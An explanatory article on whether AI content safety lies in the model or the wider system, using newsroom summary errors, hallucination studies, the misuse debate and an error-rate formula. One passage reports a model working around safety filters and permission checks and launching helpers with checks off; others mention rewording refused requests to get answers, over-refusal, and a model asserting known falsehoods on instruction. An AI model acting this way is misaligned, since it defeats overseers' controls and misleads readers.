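# Is the safety of AI-generated content a property of the model or of the system around it?

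## What the question asks

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in response to a written request. Newspapers use it to draft summaries, shops use it to describe their goods, and many people use it directly through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of what it produces is false or harmful in other ways. Every such tool is built around a model, a trained network that produces an output from an input. What readers see usually also depends on other parts of the system, such as search software, filters, editors, publishing rules, labels and corrections. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much the safety of the result depends on the model and how much on everything around it.

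The financial news company Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles in January 2025. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, according to a New York Times report relayed by Roush (2025) in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. One faulty summary appeared above a story on car tariffs. The article correctly reported that President Trump would announce the tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong time for a broader tariff action. Anyone who read only the bullet points came away with a false belief even though the article was correct.

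### From prompt to reader

Suppose an editor at a news site wants a story summarized in three bullet points. She pastes the story into a writing tool and types an instruction, called the prompt. A mistake can enter before any AI runs. If the story misstates the event, even a perfectly faithful summary will repeat the error. A tight prompt, such as "use only what is in this article", leaves less room for other mistakes.

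The model writes a draft, and it may give an event the wrong date or attribute one official's remark to another. A good model can also catch an error, for instance by flagging two conflicting dates in the story.

Many tools add a search step, in which software queries the web and adds the results to the model's input. The results can include facts newer than the model's training, or pages that are years out of date. Researchers differ on what goes wrong most often. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) sorted the wrong answers that four commercial models gave to short factual questions, and found that badly worded queries and poor sources accounted for most of them. Misreading a good source was the rarest fault. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. Two leading models often had the page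 with the answer but still went wrong because other pages conflicted with it. The questions in this second study were harder and concerned facts that change quickly, which probably explains much of the difference.

Filters are software that blocks or alters output according to a rule. A filter can remove a slur or a broken link, but it can also cut the one sentence that qualified a claim, or block an accurate story about abuse because of the words it uses. The **product** is the model together with the search, filters and standing instructions that a company ships with it.

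Then the editor reads the draft. Her job is now **verification**, which means checking whether a claim is true or whether its source supports it. **Grounding** is narrower and concerns only whether the cited source supports the claim. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistaken article is well grounded but false. Some citations point to web addresses that the product made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) put these at 4.8% of the addresses cited by eight models with search and 10.7% of those cited by two "deep research" agents, which run long chains of searches and write up the results. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent may only cite pages it has opened, though nobody outside the company can confirm that.

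Human checking also misses errors. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases in *AI in journalism*. The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, in words he had never used. Whether a person or the AI added the quotation marks, checking his actual remarks would have exposed the mistake. In April 2026, the website Space Daily ran an article whose first sentence was the AI tool's note to its user that it now had all the sources it needed, so it seems unlikely that anyone had read the piece. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the Daily Beast tried AI for 150-word news summaries and an error got through despite guardrails.

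The decision whether to publish falls under **governance**, the rules and roles that determine who may publish, on what conditions, and who answers for errors. Bloomberg told the Times that its journalists have "full control over whether a summary appears", before and after publication, a statement that Darcy (2025) said caught the newsroom's attention. Such control removes errors if journalists have time to use it, but more errors reach readers when summaries appear before anyone checks them. Governance also covers matters other than accuracy. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a column by a Harvard economist because he had used AI to condense it, against the paper's code. Within two weeks the Wall Street Journal defended a column that a hedge fund billionaire had written with AI, arguing that the opinion was really his. In Tobitt's account, neither dispute concerned the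 column's factual accuracy.

The published summary carries a label, perhaps "AI-generated, reviewed by staff". Labels draw on **provenance**, a record of where content came from and how it changed. An accurate label may prompt a reader to check the article underneath, but a wrong one adds a false claim, however good the text is. For example, Cleveland.com put a reporter's byline on a story she had neither written nor reviewed. The site later moved the story to a desk that uses AI tools.

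The last step is correction, which protects later readers but does little for earlier ones, who may never see it. Correction can also improve the model that writes the drafts. Bloomberg's subject experts evaluate the summaries to refine the model, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*, so the mistakes they find may make later drafts better.

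The **system** is the product together with the people, rules and records that determine what readers see, how it is labelled and what happens when it is wrong. Usage of the term varies. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the boundary between model and system. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers set during training) plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface and other components. Their "system" is roughly the product described above, without the editor and her rules.

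### How a model comes to state something false

Training adjusts the numbers inside a language model so that it gives high probability to text like its training text. Every sentence of that text has grammar and tone, so the model learns them thoroughly, but a particular fact may appear only once or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the form a correct answer would have had.

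Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain this through an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that generates text can also do this sorting, if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it more than a certain probability. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so the sorter must make many mistakes. The researchers prove that the rate of errors in generated text is at least about twice the sorter's. It follows, roughly, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the training text is true.

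A model could avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I don't know", but models seldom reply that way. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are graded. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who tune models for high scores on such tests therefore favour guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from human raters, whose preferences steer much of the later training and who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

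News summaries are a somewhat different case because the facts are in the prompt, but models get such facts wrong too. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Bloomberg's tariff summary looks like a mistake of this kind.

Adding a search tool to a model changes the text it works from but leaves its weights unchanged. This can still greatly change the **model error rate**, the share of claims in unchecked output that are wrong, so the rate is meaningful only for a stated task and set-up. Kale asked the same models 783 questions about settled facts, first with search off and then with it on. GPT-5 rose from 75.5% correct to 90.7%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. When Haiku ran a search, 295 answers changed from wrong to right, 33 changed from right to wrong, and 143 stayed wrong.

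The choice of search tool also matters. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, GPT-5 got 71.4% right with its built-in search. It got 90.9% right when Kale ran the search separately and gave it a summary of the top two Google results. But search does not always help. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a small preliminary test, with only 25 questions per dataset, in which four models estimated quantities such as salaries and health measurements. Web access made the estimates worse overall, and one Claude model's typical error more than doubled.

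### What "unsafe" covers

People use the phrase "unsafe content" for at least three failures. The first is false claims, such as a wrong tariff date or an invented quotation. The second is content that is harmful in itself, regardless of its accuracy or its owner's intent, with sexual images of children as the clearest case. The third is **misuse**, the deliberate use of output to cause harm, even when the output is accurate. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that a phishing email may contain only ordinary office prose, because the malicious part is the page behind the link.

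A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for the others. A fact-checker with unlimited time would have caught the errors Bloomberg had to correct, but would still have passed the phishing email. A model that refuses every request for sexual images of children may still get dates wrong. So anyone who claims that a measure "makes AI content safe" needs to say which failure it is meant to prevent.

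### The two positions

Those who put the model first can argue that every product and newsroom using a model inherits its mistakes, so a single improvement benefits all of them, as well as people who ask a chatbot a question and have no editor. Checks miss some errors, so at the same **detection rate** (the share of wrong claims that checks catch before publication), a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer in the published text. Nor can the system around a weak model fully make up for it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well models find and correct false claims, and found that web search helped the weaker ones most but could still leave them behind the best models working without it. OpenAI reports that on ChatGPT traffic, with browsing switched on for both models, 4.5% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, against 12.7% for the older o3. OpenAI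 did the measuring itself, but since both models could browse, the model is the most likely source of the gap.

The opposing view comes from safety engineering, which studies accidents such as plane crashes and chemical spills. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of classifier accuracy, holds that people will always make some bad decisions and that these lead to accidents only where the structure of the system allows it. It calls claims that a component is safe "merely technical artifice" when they are made without a context of use. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) grants that work on the model can make it more reliable, but reserves the word "safety" for the whole system. It argues that designers should start with what the situation of use demands and work out from that what each component must do. This makes sense. A wrong date does no harm in a draft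 that an editor throws away, but it may move markets at the top of a Bloomberg story. An error rate that nobody would mind in television listings would be alarming in instructions for a medicine. Greater accuracy also doesn't protect against misuse, because the misused content may be entirely true.

The two camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "safe." Someone who takes it to mean that few claims are wrong will look to the model more readily than someone who takes it to mean that nobody is harmed.

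### Three questions inside one

Even with the word settled, "model or system?" bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

The question is partly about where failures originate, which can be hard to determine from outside. One Sheet, Mediaite's digest of other media newsletters, repeatedly attributed quotations to the wrong people, and twice within a few months it credited the media company Status with things Status had never published. Readers suspected AI. According to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*, the writer said he used AI only in a limited way and had typed his own misreading into his notes. Without a record of how each item was produced, nobody else can tell whether AI caused the errors. Courts face the same difficulty. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of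 producing obscene material. In Sun and colleagues' account, the court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew the material out.

The best place to prevent a failure depends on what each remedy requires and how much it catches, and is not necessarily where the failure began. A model may introduce a wrong date into a summary, but an editor with the article open can catch it in seconds. In a private chat, no editor checks the date, so either the developer of the model or product must prevent the error or the user must notice it.

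The question is partly about whether to test a model alone or the system people will use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" work, which examines a general-purpose model apart from any particular application, from the "downstream" work of traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on given roads at given speeds. The same choice arises in testing models that use search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, gives every model the same search engine because results depend so heavily on the tool. This allows a fair comparison of models, but it does not measure how often a product with a different search engine will be wrong, or how many of its mistakes a busy editor will miss.

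An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the next, but people arguing about AI content often assume it does. Some reason that errors begin in the model, so developers should fix the model, and so evaluators should test it. Others reason that editors can catch errors, so the model's accuracy hardly matters. Each step in this reasoning needs its own evidence.

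## The argument that safety depends on context, and the replies

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay titled "AI safety is not a model property" in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They thought most of the field assumed, without saying so, that a developer or regulator can tell whether a model is safe by examining it, and they disagreed. Companies were paying testers to attack models before release, and policymakers were looking for an amount of training computation above which a model should count as risky. Narayanan and Kapoor expected limited results from both efforts, because they thought safety depends largely on where and how people use a model.

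Their argument mainly concerns misuse, and it has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model has no information about what somebody will do with it.
3. So the model cannot refuse the harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look the same.
4. So most defences against misuse have to lie outside the model.

Phishing is their main example. Suppose an attacker asks a model for a short email telling an employee that a project deadline has moved and that she should open the attached schedule. A project manager could make the same request, word for word, and get the same email. The attacker's email is an attack only because of its attachment, which the model never receives.

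Suppose 10,000 people ask for such an email and ten are attackers. A model that refuses everyone stops the ten attackers but also turns away 9,990 people with honest reasons. If it refuses half the requests at random, it stops about five attackers and turns away about 4,995 others. As long as the texts are alike, no rule that uses only the text can pick out the attackers better than chance. The recipient's mail software is in a much better position to identify attacks, because it has the attachment and links and can check the links against a list of known malicious addresses. It also stops phishing emails that people wrote themselves.

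Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a propagandist, who would ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. A more accurate summarizing tool would be as useful to him as to a newspaper. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

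Their third example is biology. They argued that information about pathogens was already online, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that most of an attacker's questions would look like ordinary science. This example has held up less well than the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its latest Claude model, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That conclusion does not settle whether a model can tell such a person from a student.

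### Content that is harmful whatever its use

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. One is sexual images of children, and they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. Another is memorized copyrighted text. When a model reproduces pages of a novel from its training data, the copying has happened before anyone uses the output.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another exception, but they corrected the footnote after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has consented. As with phishing emails, a model can refuse all the non-consensual images only by refusing intimate images altogether. Many developers make their models do this. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a worthwhile trade-off and say that a developer can try to enforce it in the model, at least if the model is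 closed.

The corrected footnote weakens the last step of their argument. Here the model cannot tell the good requests from the bad ones, and yet the model is a sensible place for the defence, because people lose fairly little when it refuses all nudity. Whether to refuse a whole class of requests therefore depends on how much harm the refusal prevents and how much honest use it blocks. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from people who would misuse the output, *H* the average harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *B* the average benefit that an honest user loses. Refusing everyone pays only if

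*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

In the email example *p* is one in a thousand, so *H* would have to be more than 999 times *B*. A successful phishing email may well do that much damage. But *H* counts only the harm that the refusal prevents, and if one model refuses, an attacker can write the email himself or try another model. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask developers to assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible.

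Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would add to the list of exceptions. They separate alignment, which adapts a model's behaviour to people's wishes and circumstances, from "capability control", which sets limits that hold in every context. They would prohibit detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whoever asks. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to want it, but if one answer to the wrong person could lead to a great many deaths, *H* is large enough to outweigh the laboratory's loss. The line is hard to draw because much of the knowledge behind such guidance also has ordinary uses.

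### What a model can know about its user

The claim that a model has no information about how people will use its output fits a bare chat window better than it fits many products. A company can add instructions to every prompt, such as telling the model that its users are hospital nurses, and can supply the user's earlier conversations. It can also give the model tools. For example, an email assistant that can open attachments could inspect the file that makes a phishing email dangerous.

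There is some evidence that instructions help. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model on its chat site, the site's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. But the company also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another recent Claude model. An attacker can easily claim, falsely, that he runs his company's phishing drills.

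An honest user, by contrast, may state a good reason and still be refused. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* reports a small informal test of 100 prompts, run three times on four models with and without that phrase. Adding it raised refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the result is weak evidence about current refusal rates, but it does show that a stated purpose is a poor substitute for a checked one. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data, studied refusals that block people defending computer networks. It recommends that the system supply proof of authorization as a separate signal, so that the model can use context verified elsewhere instead of relying on text in the prompt.

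Account history is useful in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can judge an account with hundreds of queries much more easily than a single request, especially once an attack has happened and investigators can trace it back. They see this as work for human analysts after the event. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they consider giving the model itself much more information about the user. They grant that this would make intent easier to judge, but object that it would break the basic computer security rule that each component gets only the access it needs, and that it would give attackers a new way to steal personal data.

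That objection is about cost, so the claim that the model lacks context describes how companies build products, which could change. The claim is strongest when the user is a determined attacker. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask the model for the text and attach the malicious file elsewhere, and no tool will show the model a file that he keeps from it. An editor using a summarizing tool has no reason to hide context and will usually tell it whatever improves the summary.

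### Partial answers

Even a model that cannot judge intent has options besides answering in full or refusing. OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models to do one or the other, depending on what the user seemed to want. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the company's switch to training based on the safety of the answer. They found the old approach brittle when users hid their intent, and especially unsuitable for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but further detail may help an attacker. For example, a model can explain to anyone how a type of computer virus spreads but leave out the working code.

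This avoids the third step of the argument for questions that have a safe general answer, but it does little about phishing. An email asking someone to open an attachment has no harmless part that the model could write for everyone, and it needs no technical detail that the model could withhold. The same is true of summaries of news stories, so the disinformation example remains unanswered.

### One model, two products

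Anthropic's current products show how far a company can vary the safeguards while keeping the model fixed. On September 1, 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic says the two share "identical model weights", the numbers set by training. Fable has additional safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for users who pass a verification programme. The previous pair, from June, also shared one model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 handed risky requests in these fields to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could not reason well enough to complete them. The 5.1 model also powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review,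 and is available to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers.

Anthropic judged this model fit for release to everyone with one set of safeguards and to a vetted few with another, so whether it is safe to release has no single answer. This clearly illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that one must name a context before asking about safety.

Their conclusion that defences should lie mainly outside the model gets less support. Anthropic needs the additional safeguards because the model is so capable. It says that Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability led it to choose a wider safety margin, even though this blocks some harmless work, and a weaker model would presumably have needed a narrower one. Both versions also have whatever refusals training put into the weights. The outer layers depend on the model too, because a filter gives less protection if the model sometimes finds a way round it.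 Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper programs with those checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

It is also hard to say how much harm the safeguards prevent. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a way of defeating Fable's protections with the most serious consequences, but it ran most of its tests in-house. Comparing the number of real incidents with each version would not settle the question either, because vetted specialists and the general public would behave differently even with the same product.

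Fable's safeguards also cast doubt on the idea that defences outside the model avoid needless refusals. Two practitioners writing for SANS, an organization that trains security staff, say they quickly "hit a wall" when they tried the June version for cybersecurity work. Anthropic says version 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. These alarms come from classifiers, separate programs that sort requests into risky and acceptable ones. A classifier that reads only the conversation lacks the same facts as the model, so what a safeguard can check matters more than whether it is inside or outside the model. Mail software, for example, catches phishing because it has the link, and without the link it would do no better than the model.

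According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for software engineers, the web security company Cloudflare has reported that a model's refusals in security work are real but too inconsistent to be the only barrier. Rewording a refused request can be enough to get an answer. Cloudflare therefore wants additional safeguards on any powerful hacking model that becomes generally available.

### When the weights are public

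Anthropic can offer one model on different terms only because it keeps the weights on machines it controls. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, instructions or account checks. The developer can then build in safeguards only through training, which looks like a serious objection to the view that defences belong outside the model.

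Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that mail scanners and similar defences still work, whichever model wrote the email. They suggest that if most protection comes from such defences, publishing a model's weights may not make much difference to safety. They accept that closed models have an advantage, since the provider can monitor queries and trace misuse, and they want a separate comparison for each kind of misuse. In early 2024 they rated the added risk from open models as low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The software rating predates models such as Mythos 5, which *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, describes as able to crack software that people had believed secure. Mythos is closed, so it does not show that the rating was wrong for the open models of 2024. If someone published the weights of an equally capable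 model, the rating would need redoing.

Protection built into the weights may not last, either. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish between suppressing an ability and removing it. Training a model to refuse mostly suppresses the ability, because the knowledge stays in the weights and further training can bring it back. To remove the ability, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but this means finding nearly every document that teaches it, and the model may still work out the missing knowledge from harmless texts. The developer can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" something, but the knowledge can re-emerge from traces that remain. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no single kind of control is enough and recommend combining limits on the data, the training and the surrounding system. With an open model, whoever runs it decides whether to keep the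 surrounding system.

So open weights give developers a strong reason to work on the model itself, but less hope that the work will last. Neither point matters much for phishing, where the model had no good grounds to refuse. That leaves defences at the receiving end, which developers do not usually pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, once any picture may be AI-generated, a realistic picture is no longer evidence that something happened, and everyone has to learn to judge pictures differently. They still prefer to spread the burden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later defence of their position, argues that denying most people access to powerful models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

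### "Sometimes a model property"

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with several of the essay's points and rejects others. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, while other safety measures belong in the product or the setting where people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either one unhelpful.

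The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to refuse is useful, and they qualify their opening claim with the phrase "with a few exceptions". They would still look outside the model first and make exceptions, while O'Keefe would decide each case without a presumption.

O'Keefe also uses "model property" in a different sense from Narayanan and Kapoor. They start from what makes an output harmful, whereas he asks where somebody should intervene, so it is possible to agree with both. Whether a car hurts anyone depends on the driver, the road and the weather, but the manufacturer still has to fit good brakes. Similarly, the harm in the intimate-image footnote depends on consent, but developers put the remedy in the model. O'Keefe's version therefore seems the better guide to action. It leaves open how to choose where to intervene, and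 the earlier comparison of harm prevented with honest use blocked is one way to decide.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports a further argument for acting on the model: some outputs are harmful in themselves, and developers can stop those most efficiently before release. The paper finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but declines to say which side is right.

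### What safety engineers add

Engineers considered safety in context long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *Why Failure-Based Thinking Is Not Enough for AI Safety* applies the method to AI. It treats the model as one component alongside the operators, organization, technical infrastructure and regulators, and tells analysts to check whether the controls around the model are adequate for the conditions they will operate in.

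A news site could easily have an accident of this sort. Suppose a model accurately summarizes a story, and then the police revise the number of injured. A reporter updates the story, but the old summary stays above it because no rule requires anyone to replace it. Readers get the wrong number even though the model made no error and the reporter did her job. More thorough testing of the model would not have revealed the problem.

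McDermid and colleagues describe a "downstream" approach to safety, which assesses a system where people use it. The analysis starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose. Engineers trace the hazard back to the human or technical failures that could cause it, then add controls so that no single failure is enough to cause it. The paper uses a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can use. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

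"Upstream" safety, the study of a general-purpose model apart from its applications, has a counterpart in car manufacturing, where one standard allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues say that this is hard in practice even for an electric motor, because one maker may fit a motor to each wheel and another may put a single motor on the rear axle. The engineers then have to consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible applications to consider, including legal letters, recipes and news summaries.

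The component still matters. Safety engineers duplicate parts and vary their design, but they also demand very reliable parts where a failure would be serious. In some tests of chatbots, tens of percent of attempts to defeat the safeguards succeeded, whereas traditional engineering may aim for one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or fewer. McDermid and colleagues point out that judging even this gap requires knowing how the system will be used. A jailbroken laboratory assistant may do much more harm than a jailbroken recipe assistant, which might just embarrass its owner.

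They also warn that extra layers help less when the layers fail together, which engineers call a common mode failure. Two models trained on the same data, or an assistant and a guard built from the same underlying model, probably share limitations, so using one to check the other may add little. The result is **correlated errors**, mistakes that two checkers, or a writer and a checker, tend to make on the same items. An editor who asks a chatbot to check a chatbot's summary may therefore gain little safety. In such cases, a property of the models limits what the system around them can achieve.

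### From misuse to mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude inaccuracy from their argument. They say it makes sense to study models when the concern is that people rely too much on flawed ones, for example for legal or medical advice. They cite an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly.

The argument that safety depends on context largely fails for factual errors. A wrong polling date given as fact is wrong in every setting, whereas the same email can be harmless or phishing depending on its attachment. To get the date right, the model needs a good source but does not need to know what the user intends. A voter or an editor will gladly provide that source or let the software search for it, while an attacker hides what the email is for. Getting more dates right also takes nothing away from honest users,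 so developers do not have to choose between stopping attackers and serving everyone else. Without that trade-off, the argument gives no reason to put the defence outside the model. Checking answers may still catch errors at a lower cost than better training does, but this would have to be measured.

Context does matter when a model is unsure. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, counting both, is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. In a hypothetical example, a cautious model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, while a bolder one answers 68 correctly and 18 wrongly. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, both score 50. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good,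 the cautious model scores 10 and the bolder one −22. The bolder model is at least as good for a pub quiz but plainly worse for drug doses, so the developer cannot choose one level of caution that is right for every user.

Instructions can also change how truthful a model is. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it "knows to be false" more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. A company that builds such instructions into its product can therefore show readers false statements even though the model could have given true ones. How software turns a model's probabilities into text also matters. *AI as systems, not just models* compares the model to a car's engine and notes that a product may generate several answers and pick the best by some measure of quality. If the measure is good, the product may make fewer mistakes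 with the same weights.

The harm from a wrong polling date still depends on who receives it. An election official who sees it in a draft leaflet will correct it, but a first-time voter may arrive the day after the polls have closed.

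## How model errors become published errors

To judge what a better model is worth, we need to connect the errors a model makes with the errors that reach readers, as the formula below does. The formula is a simplification made for this reference, and the newsroom in the example is invented.

Suppose a model drafts *V* claims a month for a newsroom, where a claim is a single statement that is either right or wrong. If the model error rate is *e*, the drafts contain *V* × *e* wrong claims. Reviewers catch a share *d* of these (the detection rate), which leaves *V* × *e* × (1 − *d*) wrong claims after review.

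More errors can enter later, for example when somebody puts a bad headline on a correct story. If *s* is the number of such errors per claim, then

wrong claims published = *V* × [*e* × (1 − *d*) + *s*].

The factor 1 − *d* does not apply to *s*, because the reviewers have finished by then. The formula assumes that reviewers correct the errors they catch and never make a correct claim wrong. It also counts all wrong claims equally, regardless of how much harm they do.

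### A worked example

If a newsroom's drafts contain 20,000 claims and 5% are wrong, there are 1,000 wrong claims. Reviewers who detect 80% of them catch 800, and the newsroom publishes the other 200, assuming for now that no errors are added later.

The newsroom then switches to a model with half the error rate. The drafts now contain 500 wrong claims, and if reviewers still catch 80% of them, 100 get through. But reviewers may notice that the drafts have improved and read less carefully. If they catch only 60%, they miss 200, as many as before. The newsroom could also lose the gain by doubling its output, even if reviewers stay as careful.

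| | *V* | *e* | *d* | Wrong claims published | Share of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20,000 | 5% | 80% | 200 | 1% |
| New model | 20,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 100 | 0.5% |
| New model, relaxed reviewers | 20,000 | 2.5% | 60% | 200 | 1% |
| New model, doubled output | 40,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 200 | 0.5% |

In general, if *e* falls by a factor of *k*, the gain disappears once *V* × (1 − *d*) grows by the same factor. Smaller changes in *V* and *d* can combine to do this. With the new model, 40% more output and a detection rate of about 71% also bring the count back to 200.

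The more errors reviewers were catching, the smaller the decline in their performance that would cancel an improvement in the model. If they caught 98% of errors before, a fall to 96% doubles the share they miss and cancels the halving of *e*. If they caught 80%, they would have to fall by 20 points, to 60%. If *e* fell to a sixth of its earlier value, the rate of published errors would drop even if these 80% reviewers stopped checking altogether, because the share they miss would grow only fivefold, from 20% to 100%.

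The last two rows of the table have the same number of errors but different rates. Dividing the formula by *V* gives the published error rate, *e* × (1 − *d*) + *s*, so higher volume raises the number of errors but not the rate, as long as the checks keep up. Someone who reads ten claims a day cares about the rate and is better off with the new model even after output doubles. The people the newsroom writes about have more reason to care about the number, because as many false statements circulate as before. Bloomberg's three dozen corrected summaries are a count of only the errors somebody noticed, and we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many summaries Bloomberg published.

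### What the formula implies for the two positions

If *V* and *d* stay fixed and nothing goes wrong after review, published errors are proportional to *e*. Cutting the model's error rate by two thirds therefore cuts published errors by two thirds, whether the reviewers are good or bad. This is the best argument for putting the model first. A better model also prevents the most published errors where checks are weakest. Across 20,000 claims, halving a 5% error rate removes 500 errors in private chats with no reviewer, compared with 100 in the newsroom.

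But halving the reviewers' miss rate has the same effect in the formula as halving the model's error rate. Raising *d* from 80% to 90% halves the share of errors that reviewers miss, which also cuts the newsroom's count from 200 to 100. The choice between the two remedies therefore depends on what each costs and on whether the improvement lasts.

There is no unique way to divide credit for the newsroom's accuracy between the model and the checks, because their effects multiply. The new model halves the number of published errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors divide it by five, whichever is added first. With the old model and no checks, the newsroom would publish 1,000 wrong claims. With both the new model and the reviewers, it publishes 100, which is 900 fewer. The new model accounts for 500 of that reduction if it is added first, but only 100 if it is added after the reviewers,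 who would already have removed 800. Its share of the improvement is therefore 56% or 11%, depending on the order. Averaging the two would give a single figure, but only by convention.

### When the terms affect one another

So far the example has changed one term at a time, but in practice changing one often changes another, partly because reviewers adjust their effort. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied routine error checking on the premise that people's motivation depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is.

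Limited time is another. In the table, output doubles while *d* stays at 80%, which takes twice as much reviewing. Suppose instead that the reviewers can check only 16,000 claims a month and catch every error in those. With 20,000 claims, *d* is still 80%. With 40,000 claims, it falls to 40%, and the newsroom publishes 600 wrong claims despite its better model. Even a 20% increase in output, to 24,000 claims, cancels the benefit of the new model, because the number of unchecked claims doubles from 4,000 to 8,000.

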